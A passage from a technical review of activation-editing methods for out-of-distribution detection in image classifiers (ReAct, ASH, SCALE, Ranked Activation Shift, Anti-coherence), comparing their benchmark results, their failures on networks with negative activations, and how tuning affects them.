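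| Ranked Activation Shift | 76.17% | 76.04% | −0.13 |
| SCALE | 76.18% | 76.18% | 0.00 |

Baseline accuracies differ by up to 1.1 points, about as much as the edits lower accuracy, so the change from each method's own baseline is more informative than its final accuracy. Djurisic and colleagues compare ReAct's 73.75% with their own baseline of 76.13%, so ReAct appears to lose 2.38 points. Measured against ReAct's own baseline, the loss is only 0.18 points larger than ASH-S's.

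The loss also depends on p. With ReAct, accuracy falls from 75.12% at p = 99 to 74.76% at p = 95 and 67.14% at p = 65. With ASH-S, a higher p removes more activations, so accuracy falls as p rises, from 76.01% at p = 65 to 64.98% at p = 99. ASH-B loses accuracy at low values of p, because it then overwrites most of an image's activations with one constant. At p = 0, all activations of an image are equal, so the classifier is useless.

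Ranked Activation Shift has almost no effect on accuracy, even though it replaces every activation value. Across eight combinations of ID data and network, the largest change was a loss of 0.21 points, on ImageNet-200. The order of the units by activation is therefore nearly enough for classification. Guglielmo and Masana also tested several edits on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, and on average all of them kept accuracy close to the unedited network's.

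### Keeping the original label

Sun and colleagues point out that a system can avoid any loss of accuracy by using the edited activations only for the detection score. If the detector accepts an image, the system classifies it with the original activations, so the image gets the same label that the unedited network would have given it. The system still rejects about 5% of ID images at the usual threshold, and these get no label.

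Sun and colleagues don't measure how much computation this remedy adds, but for an edit to the penultimate layer the amount is very small. On a ResNet-50 with a thousand classes, the system has to store 2,048 numbers and run the last layer a second time. That takes about 2 million multiplications, or 0.05% of the roughly 4 billion in the whole network. An edit at block 3 would add about a fifth to the computation, because the system would have to run block 4 twice.

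Djurisic and colleagues prefer a single pipeline for classification and out-of-distribution detection, and call a separate one "cumbersome". A second pipeline is cumbersome if it repeats much of the network, but not if it repeats only the final linear layer, as with an edit to the penultimate layer. Classifying from the unedited activations avoids the loss of accuracy, so a small loss from the edit is no reason to prefer one penultimate edit over another.

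The score and the label may refer to different classes. An image can get a high score because its edited activations strongly support one class, even though its label, computed from the original activations, is another. With ASH-S at p = 90, editing changes accuracy on the ImageNet test images by 1.15 percentage points, so the two predictions must differ for at least 1.15% of them.

### What each method needs

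Any detector needs some ID images to set its threshold, so the table lists only the data that the edit itself needs. This data matters most when someone deploys a network without access to its training data. "Tuning data" means the images researchers used to choose settings such as p.

| Method | ID data | Labels | Gradients | Tuning data | Batch normalisation | Pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
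| ReAct | yes | no | no | noise or OOD images | no | no |
| ASH | no | no | no | OOD images | no | no |
| DICE | yes | no | no | noise or OOD images | no | no |
| SCALE | no | no | no | OOD images | no | no |
| LTS | no | no | no | p = 95 suited all networks tested | no | no |
| AdaSCALE | about ten images | no | yes, but random pixels work about as well | OOD images | no | no |
| Catalyst | yes | no | no | noisy copies of ID images | no | yes |
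| DAVIS | for tuning only | no | no | noisy copies of ID images | no | yes |
| BATS | only without batch normalisation | no | no | one setting, λ, to choose | yes, or ID data | no |
| VRA | yes | no | no | noise images | no | no |
| OptFS | yes | no, uses predicted classes | no | none | no | no |
| Ranked Activation Shift | yes | no | no | none | no | no |

A method marked "yes" under ID data may not need the full training set. Guglielmo and Masana found that a few images were enough for Ranked Activation Shift to improve on the energy score, and that images held back from training worked almost as well as training images. The method sorts each image's activations, which made inference about 6% slower on a ResNet-18.

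## Why the methods break when activations can be negative

Researchers developed ReAct, ASH and SCALE mainly on networks that apply a ReLU before the last layer, so their penultimate activations are never negative. In many newer networks, these activations can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet networks on a public leaderboard, and eight can have negative penultimate activations. On such networks, ASH often ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones, and SCALE can do worse than the energy score alone.

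### Where the negative values come from

Kim and colleagues attribute the negative values to layer normalisation, which the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B use near the end of the network. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the image's own activations from each activation, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each unit. Subtracting the mean leaves values on both sides of zero, and no ReLU follows to remove the negative ones.

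Each image's activations therefore sum to zero before the learned scale and shift. The scale and shift change this sum, but the positive and negative values still largely cancel when a detector adds them up.

EfficientNet's negative activations come instead from SiLU, a smooth function it uses in place of the ReLU. SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28, so these negative activations are small, while those of a ViT can be as large as its positive ones.

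### How cancellation breaks the scaling factor

In SCALE and ASH-S, the scaling factor is exp(r), where r is the total activation divided by the sum of the largest activations. With negative activations, the total can be close to zero or negative, so r no longer measures how widely the activation is spread.

The following example compares two images with six units each, taking the top two as the largest activations:

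| | (4, 3, 1, −1, −2, −2.5) | (4, 3, 1, −2, −2.5, −2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all activations | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the top two | 7 | 7 |
| r | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| r with absolute values | 1.93 | 2.19 |

The second image has the same positive activations as the first and stronger negative ones, so its activity is more widely spread. It should have the larger r, and it does if the detector sums absolute values. But if the detector sums the signed values, the stronger negative activations cancel more of the positive ones, so r is smaller.

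The effect of the percentile p also becomes unpredictable. On a ReLU network, r can only fall as more units count as large. For the first image above, r falls from 0.63 with one large unit to 0.36 with two and 0.31 with three, then rises to 0.36 with four and 0.50 with five.

If all activations sum to nearly zero for every image, r is also close to zero and exp(r) is close to 1. SCALE then hardly changes the activations, and its results should be similar to those of the energy score. SCALE does worse if r is larger for OOD images than for in-distribution (ID) images. Kim and colleagues found that on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, r no longer separates ID from OOD images and can be larger for OOD images. SCALE's original derivation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a ReLU has removed the negative values.

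### Results on ten networks

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues published a comparison of detectors on ten ImageNet networks. The table gives the average AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets. The first three networks have only non-negative penultimate activations, and the other seven have negative ones too. SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B are also transformers.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE |
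|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.21% | 84.00% | 83.71% | 86.92% | 89.53% | 90.24% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.19% | 84.52% | 84.31% | 87.65% | 89.68% | 90.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.00% | 81.61% | 81.33% | 83.36% | 85.47% | 86.66% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.62% | 77.08% | 72.05% | 78.71% | 22.89% | 68.31% |
| Swin-B | 79.33% | 72.15% | 64.20% | 81.47% | 23.63% | 63.58% |
| SwinV2-B | 81.75% | 78.12% | 72.82% | 84.87% | 20.41% | 51.24% |
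| ConvNeXt-B | 80.33% | 73.80% | 57.63% | 80.10% | 26.60% | 64.32% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.01% | 81.49% | 77.71% | 74.73% | 52.26% | 80.49% |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.81% | 81.51% | 78.72% | 84.94% | 20.13% | 66.84% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.47% | 74.38% | 66.60% | 77.71% | 47.94% | 50.79% |

ASH-S and SCALE are the two best methods in the table on all three ReLU networks, but ASH-S is the worst on all seven of the other networks.

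On ViT-B/16, ASH-S has an average AUROC of 22.89%, which means it gives the OOD image a higher score than the in-distribution image in about 77% of pairs. This reversal is strongest on iNaturalist, where the AUROC is 9.75% on ViT-B/16 and 4.49% on ConvNeXt-B, compared with 34.41% and 33.64% on SSB-Hard. The edited activations therefore still contain a lot of information about which images are unfamiliar, but the score ranks the images in the wrong order. Reversing every score would raise the ViT-B/16 average to 77.11%, which is better than the energy score. The same change would lower ASH-S on ResNet-50 to 10.47%, so a detector's designer would need OOD images to know which networks require it.

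### The energy score is also weak

Some of the problem exists before the activations are edited. The energy score does better than the maximum softmax probability on all three ReLU networks but 5 to 23 points worse on all seven others.

Part of the reason is that the energy score adds more to the maximum logit when an image's softmax probability is low. OOD images tend to have lower softmax probabilities, so their scores rise more than those of in-distribution images. This hardly matters on ResNet-50, where the maximum logit separates the images well and dominates the score, but on ConvNeXt-B it lowers AUROC from 73.80% with the maximum logit to 57.63% with the energy score.

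The energy score's weakness also depends on the trained weights. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested a Swin-B with weights from another source. On the same five OOD sets, the energy score had an average AUROC of 86.2%, 22 points higher than in the table above. Across all eight of the paper's OOD sets, SCALE averaged 85.0%, slightly better than the energy score's 84.0%. Negative activations therefore make SCALE unreliable, but they don't guarantee that it fails.

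ASH failed with the other weights too. Yang and colleagues report average AUROCs for ASH of 53.4% on Swin-B and 36.8% on ViT-B/16, where the energy score averaged 79.3%. They suggest that ASH depends on the sparse activations that ReLU networks produce.

### Why pruning fails even without a scaling factor

ASH-P prunes the smaller activations without rescaling the rest, so a broken r can't affect it. It still fails. Guglielmo and Masana tested all three versions of ASH on four networks with negative activations, and report these average AUROCs on the OpenOOD sets:

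| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 72.35% | 69.36% | 59.36% | 76.76% |
| ReAct | 79.12% | 77.87% | 80.85% | 84.27% |
| ASH-P | 22.32% | 31.68% | 16.89% | 63.24% |
| ASH-B | 52.57% | 31.01% | 65.33% | 47.50% |
| ASH-S | 22.68% | 32.59% | 26.86% | 56.18% |
| SCALE | 68.64% | 60.10% | 65.22% | 59.05% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 81.48% | 83.31% | 84.86% | 83.78% |

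On ViT-B/16, ASH-P and ASH-S have almost the same AUROC, and SCALE stays within 4 points of the energy score. A scaling factor close to 1 would produce both results, so most of the damage in ASH-S on this network comes from pruning. Guglielmo and Masana list ASH-P as applicable to transformers and blame the ratio for the failures of ASH-S and SCALE, but their ASH-P result shows that the ratio can't be the full explanation.

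In a ReLU network, the smallest activations are zero or close to it, so removing them changes little. In a ViT, the smallest activations are the most negative, and they can affect the logits as much as the largest do, because a strongly negative activation multiplied by a negative weight adds to a logit. If a class has the weights (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1), the two images in the earlier example have logits of 11.5 and 12.3, of which the negative activations contribute 4.5 and 5.3. Keeping only the top two units turns both images into (4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), so any last layer would give them the same logits.

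Losing this information could bring AUROC down to 50% but doesn't explain a reversed ranking, which probably comes from the activations that remain. Kim and colleagues found that OOD images have more extreme activations than ID images, both positive and negative, on networks with layer normalisation. ASH keeps the positive extremes and removes the negative activations that would partly offset them.

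Tuning didn't prevent the failure. Kim and colleagues used OOD validation images to choose p for ASH-S from values between 65 and 95. On six of the seven networks with negative activations, the best value was 65, which prunes the least. But even p = 65 removes all the negative activations if they make up about half of the total.

ASH-B has a further problem because it sets every remaining unit to a constant that depends on the total activation, which can be close to zero or negative. When the total is negative, the image's strongest positive activations become negative.

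VRA caps activations as ReAct does, but also sets those below a lower threshold to zero. Its results are further evidence against pruning. On ViT-B/16, Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 41.40% for VRA and 78.71% for ReAct. The two methods also used different caps, but that is unlikely to account for a 37-point difference. VRA's AUROC is also below 42% on DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B, though VRA improves on the energy score with the Swin networks and ConvNeXt-B.

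ReAct leaves negative activations unchanged. It improves on the energy score with six of the seven networks but is 3 points worse with DeiT3-B. LAPS limits activations at both ends and does better than ReAct on all seven, with its largest advantage on DeiT3-B (83.81% compared with 74.73%). This is consistent with the finding that OOD activations are extreme in both directions. OptFS also does well, with an AUROC between 82% and 86% on all seven. Because it weights values by their contribution to the predicted class, it can keep negative activations that support that class.

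### ReLU and absolute values

The simplest way to fix SCALE's ratio, r, is to apply a ReLU to the activations before computing it. LTS does this and then scales the logits. Regmi describes LTS as a response to the poor results of earlier methods on other architectures. The ReLU affects only r, so the network still computes its logits from all the activations.

A ReLU keeps r from falling below 1, but it also stops negative activations from affecting r. In the earlier example, both images become (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and have an r of 8/7, or about 1.14, even though their negative activations differed.

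Kim and colleagues propose the Absolute Fix, which takes the absolute value of every activation and uses these values to find the percentile and compute r. A strongly negative activation then counts as a large one. Nothing changes on a ReLU network, because its activations already equal their absolute values. Kim and colleagues tested both repairs with SCALE. The last column shows the results for the absolute-value version with an added penalty they call Anti-coherence.

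| Network | SCALE | SCALE with ReLU | SCALE with absolute values | With Anti-coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 68.31% | 78.73% | 81.59% | 82.92% |
| Swin-B | 63.58% | 76.06% | 77.51% | 83.29% |
| SwinV2-B | 51.24% | 76.72% | 81.05% | 85.06% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.32% | 79.62% | 81.45% | 86.32% |
| DeiT3-B | 80.49% | 80.19% | 80.49% | 83.44% |
| BEiTv2-B | 66.84% | 75.38% | 81.17% | 86.00% |
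| EfficientNet-B1 | 50.79% | 67.30% | 80.89% | 82.52% |

Absolute values give a higher average AUROC than the ReLU on every network. On BEiTv2-B, SCALE with the ReLU is still worse than the energy score (78.72%). LTS is also slightly worse than the energy score on two networks, with 78.23% on BEiTv2-B and 64.32% on EfficientNet-B1.

On DeiT3-B, using absolute values leaves SCALE's average AUROC unchanged, though it lowers FPR95 from 65.09% to 62.53%. AUROC rises by 2.82 points on SSB-Hard and 1.58 on iNaturalist, but drops of 3.52 on Textures and 1.46 on OpenImage-O offset these gains. The original SCALE also needed less correction on this network, because it already did better than the energy score. Kim and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to irregularities in how often very large absolute values occur.

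The largest advantage over the ReLU, 13.59 points, is on EfficientNet-B1. Kim and colleagues say their method works because OOD images have extreme activations on both sides of zero. That explanation doesn't fit EfficientNet-B1, which lacks this pattern because SiLU prevents large negative activations, as they acknowledge. They don't explain why absolute values help so much there.

Comparing SCALE with absolute values to the energy score also overstates what the new ratio contributes, because a large factor, even one that is the same for every image, would make the energy score almost equal to the maximum logit. On ConvNeXt-B, the maximum logit alone beats the energy score by 16.2 AUROC points, and SCALE with absolute values beats it by 23.8. On DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B, SCALE with absolute values does slightly worse than the maximum logit. Absolute values prevent the collapse, but SCALE still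 does worse than the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, on four of the seven networks: Swin-B, SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B.

### The Anti-coherence penalty

The Anti-coherence penalty uses the weights of the predicted class, which r ignores. A unit's activation times its weight is positive if the two have the same sign, and negative if they don't. Let Cₚ be the sum of the positive products and Cₙ the sum of the negative ones with the minus signs removed. The logit, leaving out the constant b, is Cₚ − Cₙ, and Anti-coherence is the share of the contributions that count against the class:

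A = Cₙ / (Cₚ + Cₙ)

The detector computes r with absolute values and scales the activations by exp(r − λA), where λ controls the strength of the penalty from A.

Suppose the activations are (4, 3, 1, −1, −2, −2.5) and the predicted class has weights (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1). The products are 4, 3, 1, 1, −2 and 2.5, so Cₚ is 11.5, Cₙ is 2, and A is 2/13.5, or 0.15. With λ = 12, the penalty lowers r from 1.93 to 0.15 and the scaling factor from 6.9 to 1.2. If the fifth weight were −1, every product would be positive, so A would be zero and the factor would stay at 6.9.

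The ratio of the logit to the total size of the contributions, (Cₚ − Cₙ)/(Cₚ + Cₙ), equals 1 − 2A, so subtracting λA from r has the same effect on the ranking as adding λ/2 times this ratio. The maximum logit can be high because the activations are large or because the positive contributions far outweigh the negative ones. Multiplying all the activations by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio, so the penalty gives extra weight only to the second factor.

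Kim and colleagues found that A tends to be higher for OOD images on every network they examined. Adding the penalty to SCALE with absolute values raised average AUROC by 1.33 to 5.78 points on the seven networks with negative activations. With the penalty, the method does better than the maximum softmax probability on all seven. ViT-B/16 had the smallest gain, and its FPR95 worsened from 61.10% to 63.18%.

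On the three ImageNet networks with a ReLU, the penalty adds less than a point. Kim and colleagues suggest that r already separates the images well there. The penalty can also help when no activations are negative. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where no penultimate activation is negative, the full method averages 91.62% AUROC, against 89.64% for the energy score and 86.21% for SCALE. On CIFAR-100 it averages 79.38%, slightly below both.

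Anti-coherence averages 85.81% AUROC over the ten ImageNet networks, compared with 84.74% for OptFS and 84.27% for LAPS. LAPS is slightly better on SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and BEiTv2-B, and OptFS is better by 1.10 points on EfficientNet-B1. Kim and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no training data, unlike OptFS and LAPS, but it does need OOD images to choose p and λ. The best values vary. Kim and colleagues selected λ = 3 for the two ResNets and λ = 12 for four of the other networks. Since 12 was the highest value they tried, a stronger penalty might work better on those four. Too strong a penalty lowers AUROC on MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B1, especially for Textures.

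The method is also weak on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set, where the maximum softmax probability has a higher AUROC on all seven networks with negative activations. The gap is largest on EfficientNet-B1, at 70.71% compared with 62.83%. The penalty causes part of that gap, since SCALE with absolute values reaches 65.92% without the penalty.

### Replacing values by rank

Ranked Activation Shift does not use the ratio. It replaces each activation with the value at the same rank in a reference profile of ID images, which works for both positive and negative activations. On a ViT, the reference profile includes negative values, so the most negative units stay negative and can still raise a class's logit through negative weights.

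The method would turn the two images in the earlier example into the same vector, since their units are in the same order. Even so, it does much better than the energy score on all four of Guglielmo and Masana's networks with negative activations. It also has a higher AUROC than ReAct on all of them except EfficientNet-B0.

Anti-coherence seems to be slightly better than Ranked Activation Shift by AUROC. Kim and colleagues report 82.92% for Anti-coherence on ViT-B/16 and 86.32% on ConvNeXt-B, while Guglielmo and Masana report 81.48% and 84.86% for Ranked Activation Shift. The comparison is reasonable because the two papers used the same five OOD sets, and their results for the energy score, ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE agree to within two points on both networks. But Ranked Activation Shift has no settings to tune, so unlike Anti-coherence, it doesn't need OOD images.

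### Comparison with distance-based detectors

Even the repaired methods don't perform best on networks with negative activations. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations are from the nearest class average, accounting for how activations vary together in the training data. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, it has a higher average AUROC than Anti-coherence on all seven of these networks, such as 86.77% against 82.92% on ViT-B/16. Anti-coherence has the higher average on all three ReLU networks, and the Mahalanobis detector reaches only 66.58% on ResNet-50. CADRef also separates units by whether they support the predicted class, but it compares them with class averages from training. It beats Anti-coherence on six of the seven networks with negative activations.

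An activation edit can also improve a distance-based detector. Guglielmo and Masana applied Ranked Activation Shift before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and average FPR95 fell from 33.6% to 22.1% on ConvNeXt-B and from 52.4% to 37.6% on a Swin transformer. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length gave 24.3% and 38.9%, so most of the improvement probably comes from removing differences in length.

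## When the edits make detection worse on ReLU networks

Negative activations don't explain every failure. A ResNet-18 has no negative penultimate activations, yet on networks trained on CIFAR-10, SCALE and ASH-S separate ID from OOD images much less well than the plain energy score. Guglielmo and Masana measured the following AUROCs, averaged over three trained networks:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | MNIST | House numbers | Textures | Places365 | Average |
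|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 86.36% | 88.80% | 94.32% | 91.79% | 89.47% | 89.25% | 90.00% |
| ASH-P | 85.75% | 88.21% | 93.95% | 91.30% | 89.18% | 88.47% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 85.93% | 88.29% | 92.81% | 89.12% | 89.38% | 90.35% | 89.31% |
| SCALE | 81.27% | 83.97% | 90.58% | 84.91% | 83.93% | 86.41% | 85.18% |
| ASH-S | 79.05% | 81.64% | 88.84% | 81.51% | 82.26% | 84.13% | 82.90% |
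| DICE | 77.01% | 79.67% | 90.37% | 90.02% | 81.86% | 74.67% | 82.27% |
| ASH-B | 74.11% | 76.62% | 83.16% | 73.76% | 77.43% | 79.90% | 77.50% |

SCALE and ASH-S do worse than the energy score on all six OOD sets, by an average of 4.8 and 7.1 points. Results usually vary less than this between the three networks, by about 1 point for the energy score and 2 points for these two edits. ReAct and ASH-P lose less than a point, which could be chance. ASH-B does worst of all, although Djurisic and colleagues found it about as good as ASH-S on ImageNet.

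SCALE did help on CIFAR-10 when Xu and colleagues tested it on a DenseNet-101 and when Hassan and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18. The choice of OOD sets can't explain the DenseNet result. Three of Xu and colleagues' six sets (house numbers, Textures and Places365) are also in the table above, where SCALE loses 2.8 to 6.9 points on them. If it had lost as much on the DenseNet, it would have needed to gain about 10 points on each of the other three sets, which is implausible because the energy score already averaged 94.57%. The trained networks must therefore respond differently to the same edit.

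The results also depend on the training data. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, ASH-S improves on the energy score by 1.4 points. Most of that gain comes from images of house numbers (3.3 points) and textures (2.7 points). ASH-S gains 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and loses 0.4 on TinyImageNet, the two near-OOD sets.

### Opposite activation profiles

ReAct is based on the observation that OOD images produce unusually strong activations. To check how general this is, Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's activations by size and averaged them rank by rank, separately for the ID images and for each OOD set. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the strongest activations are stronger for OOD images than for ID images, for every OOD set. On CIFAR-10, however, the strongest activations are weaker for OOD images than for ID images, and the weak activations are stronger.

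The CIFAR-10 pattern agrees with the observation of Dietterich and Guyer that images of unknown classes produce fewer strong activations. It is a bad starting point for edits that work by holding back strong activations or by rewarding widely spread ones. In the six-unit network, suppose a familiar input has the activations (6, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). Both add up to 10. With a ceiling of 3 for ReAct and the top two units counted as large for the other edits, the energy scores are:

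| Edit | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input | Lead of the familiar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| ReAct | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| ASH-P | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| ASH-B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| ASH-S | 27.3 | 31.8 | −4.5 |
| SCALE | 30.4 | 37.1 | −6.7 |

Without any edit, the energy score ranks the two inputs correctly. ReAct halves the familiar input's strongest activation and leaves the unfamiliar input unchanged, so the familiar input loses its lead. ASH-S and SCALE reverse the order because the unfamiliar input's activation is more widely spread here, which gives it a scaling factor of 5.29, compared with 3.04 for the familiar input. ASH-P has no scaling factor and keeps the familiar input's lead intact. It also comes closest of the edits to the energy score in the CIFAR-10 results.

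The ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet, follow the CIFAR-10 pattern. Since all three setups use a ResNet-18, Guglielmo and Masana infer that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset. The most informative comparison is between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet, which share their OOD sets and the same kind of ID photographs. But the ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, was also trained on five times as many classes, and the comparison includes only one ResNet-50, so the difference may not be due to the architecture.

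Clipping can still improve detection when the profile is reversed. On ImageNet-200, the version of Ranked Activation Shift that only lowers activations reduced the average energy score by 1.62 for ID images and only 0.22 for OOD images, so the two averages moved closer together, as the profile would suggest. AUROC still rose by 1.01 points because the standard deviation of the ID scores fell from 4.57 to 2.62, which more than made up for the smaller distance between the averages. On CIFAR-100, the average fell by 1.13 for ID images and 0.19 for OOD images, and AUROC rose by 1.16 points.

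### Testing SCALE's condition

SCALE's proposition depends on the condition that μ/σ, the mean of the activations divided by their standard deviation, is higher for ID images. Guglielmo and Masana measured this ratio in the four main OpenOOD setups, all of which have a ReLU before the penultimate activations. The condition holds in only one of them. In the other three, the ratio is higher for OOD images. They also measured the share directly, with the quantity

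Γ(p) = Qp/Q for OOD images − Qp/Q for ID images

where Qp/Q is again the share of the total activation that the largest activations hold. If Γ(p) is positive, the scaling factor tends to be larger for ID images, which is what SCALE needs. In the setups that violate the condition, Γ(p) is negative for most values of p. The activation profiles indicate that these are the three ResNet-18 setups, since weak peaks and a strong remainder both reduce the share held by the largest activations.

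Guglielmo and Masana conclude that, in these three setups, pruning separates ID from OOD images better than scaling does over a broad range of percentiles. The proposition doesn't prove this. Swapping the labels "ID" and "OOD" in it proves that, if the activations are rectified Gaussian and μ/σ is higher for OOD images, OOD images get the larger factor at some percentiles. But neither version implies anything about AUROC, which also depends on the logits.

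SCALE ranks images almost exactly by r + log L, where r is Q/Qp and L is the largest logit. An ID image therefore stays ahead of an OOD image as long as

L of the ID image / L of the OOD image > exp(r of the OOD image − r of the ID image)

The Gaussian example used earlier for SCALE shows how a moderate reversal in r can undo a clear difference in logits. With the ID and OOD labels swapped, r at p = 85 is 2.83 for ID images and 3.34 for OOD images, so an ID image needs a logit 1.67 times as large as an OOD image's to score higher. At p = 95 it needs one 4.53 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the average energy score, which is close to the largest logit, is 9.09 for ID images and 5.96 for OOD images, a ratio of 1.5. With the p = 85 difference in r, the average OOD image would therefore score higher than the average ID image, and at p = 95 the gap would be much larger. These numbers are illustrative,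 since real activations need not be Gaussian.

The detection results in the four setups give only partial support to the idea that pruning should win where the condition fails:

| ID data and network | Energy score | ASH-P (pruning) | SCALE (scaling) | ASH-S (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.47% | 85.18% | 82.90% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.34% | 81.29% | 81.52% |
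| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.02% | 90.29% | 90.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 85.44% | 90.42% | 89.68% |

Pruning alone beats scaling alone only on CIFAR-10, and even there it does no better than leaving the activations alone. SCALE's condition fails in three of the four setups, but SCALE improves on the energy score in three of the four, so it must help in at least two setups where the condition fails. If pruning helps whenever the condition fails, adding it to SCALE should help too. The combination, ASH-S, has an AUROC only 0.2 points higher than SCALE's on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and on CIFAR-10 the pruning makes SCALE worse by 2.3 points.

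SCALE could work despite the violated condition in at least two ways. Γ(p) is negative for most percentiles but not all, so tuning may have found a percentile at which the shares are nearly equal. Γ(p) is also a difference between averages, while detection depends on how r and the logit vary together from image to image. If the ID images with weak logits have high values of r, scaling raises the scores of images that the energy score would otherwise have rejected. A violated condition removes one reason to expect SCALE to work, but measuring μ/σ on a new network would not show whether SCALE would fail.

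### Clipping under different training methods

A broader test of ReAct comes from *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier. This is the study in which clipping made all nine scores worse on average. What sets it apart is that it varies how the networks were trained. They used four training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, and a version of CIFAR-100 that merges its hundred classes into 20 broader ones. They also used three training methods:

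- ordinary training, with an extra component that estimates how confident the network should be
- a loss that mixes the true label into the network's prediction
- a loss that lets the network abstain from classifying an image in return for a fixed reward

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained the VGG-13 five times with each method and the ResNet-18 once per configuration. They used the six OOD sets that earlier papers used for CIFAR. To group the sets by difficulty, they measured each set's distance from the training data with CLIP, the image-caption network, and used a clustering algorithm to form near, middle and far groups. House numbers fall into the middle group for the CIFAR networks and the far group for TinyImageNet. OpenOOD, which groups its sets by hand, counts house numbers as far-OOD for CIFAR.

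Their main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Imagine accepting the test images one by one, starting with the highest score. At each point, count the images accepted so far that the detector should have rejected, as a share of all the test images. AUGRC is the average of this share over the whole process. When they test OOD detection, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave out the ID images that the network misclassifies, so the images to reject are simply the OOD images. If these make up a fraction f of the test images, then

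AUGRC = f × (f/2 + (1 − f)(1 − AUROC))

With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to an AUGRC of 0.150, and an AUROC of 80% to 0.175. The two metrics therefore rank the detectors the same way on any one set of images. The unusual metric can't be the reason clipping did badly, although averaging AUGRC over several sets weights those sets differently than averaging AUROC would.

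The few favourable results were all on CIFAR-100 or its 20-class version. None were on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. This is evidence against the idea that clipping helps when there are many classes, which ReAct's much better record on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 might suggest.

The choice of ceiling may partly explain the worse detection. Sun and colleagues found that the 90th percentile worked best for their ImageNet ResNet-50, but there is no reason to expect it to suit a VGG-13 trained on small images. The type of network may also matter. In the VRA paper, ReAct also made detection worse on VGG-16, a larger version of VGG-13, even though it was trained on ImageNet.

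The training recipe can change the ranking of detectors even when the architecture and training images stay the same. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, a study by Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and found that no detector was best for all of them. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that reach higher accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. Almost every ImageNet result for ReAct, ASH and SCALE on a ResNet-50 comes from one or two sets of publicly available weights, so the published gains may not carry over to a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe.

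### How tuning enters the results

A well-tuned edit should never do much worse than the energy score, because each of these edits has a setting that hardly changes the ranking. ReAct with a very high ceiling clips nothing. SCALE with p = 0 counts every activation as large, so r is 1 and SCALE multiplies every activation by 2.72 for every image. This only moves the energy score closer to the maximum logit, whose average AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 89.90%. ASH-S with p = 0 prunes nothing and has the same effect.

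Guglielmo and Masana tuned the rival methods on held-back OOD images and describe the resulting settings as optimal. But SCALE's 85.18% on CIFAR-10 can't be its best result, since p = 0 would bring it to about 89.9%. Either the search didn't include such low percentiles, or tuning on those images led to the wrong choice. The first explanation is quite likely, given that Kim and colleagues, who found a similar drop for SCALE on CIFAR-10, only tried values between 65 and 95 for ASH-S. SCALE's failure on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to a poor choice of p. A wider search would have reduced the drop, but it would not have made SCALE useful there unless some other percentile beats the energy score.

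The choice of tuning images also affects how far a benchmark result can be trusted. According to Mondal and colleagues, papers typically tune on TinyImageNet, MNIST and house numbers when the ID data is CIFAR, and on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and NINCO when it is ImageNet. All of these are also test sets in OpenOOD. Even if the individual images differ, the designer has chosen p using the same kind of unfamiliar input that the detector is tested on, and someone who deploys a detector usually has no such sample.

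To see how much the choice of tuning set matters, Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors for a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18 on different OpenOOD tuning sets, one at a time, and recorded the FPR95 on each test set. A detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. A small advantage of one edit over another may therefore depend on the images used to tune them.

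This sensitivity is unsurprising because some edits respond sharply to their settings. ReAct's FPR95 on ImageNet more than doubles when p drops from 90 to 65. In the Gaussian example, raising p from 85 to 95 does SCALE little harm on a network whose μ/σ meets the condition, but far more on one whose μ/σ doesn't.

### Tuning without OOD data

The held-out method of Mondal and colleagues, one of the three ways they compared of choosing ReAct's ceiling, needs only the training data. In full, it has five steps:

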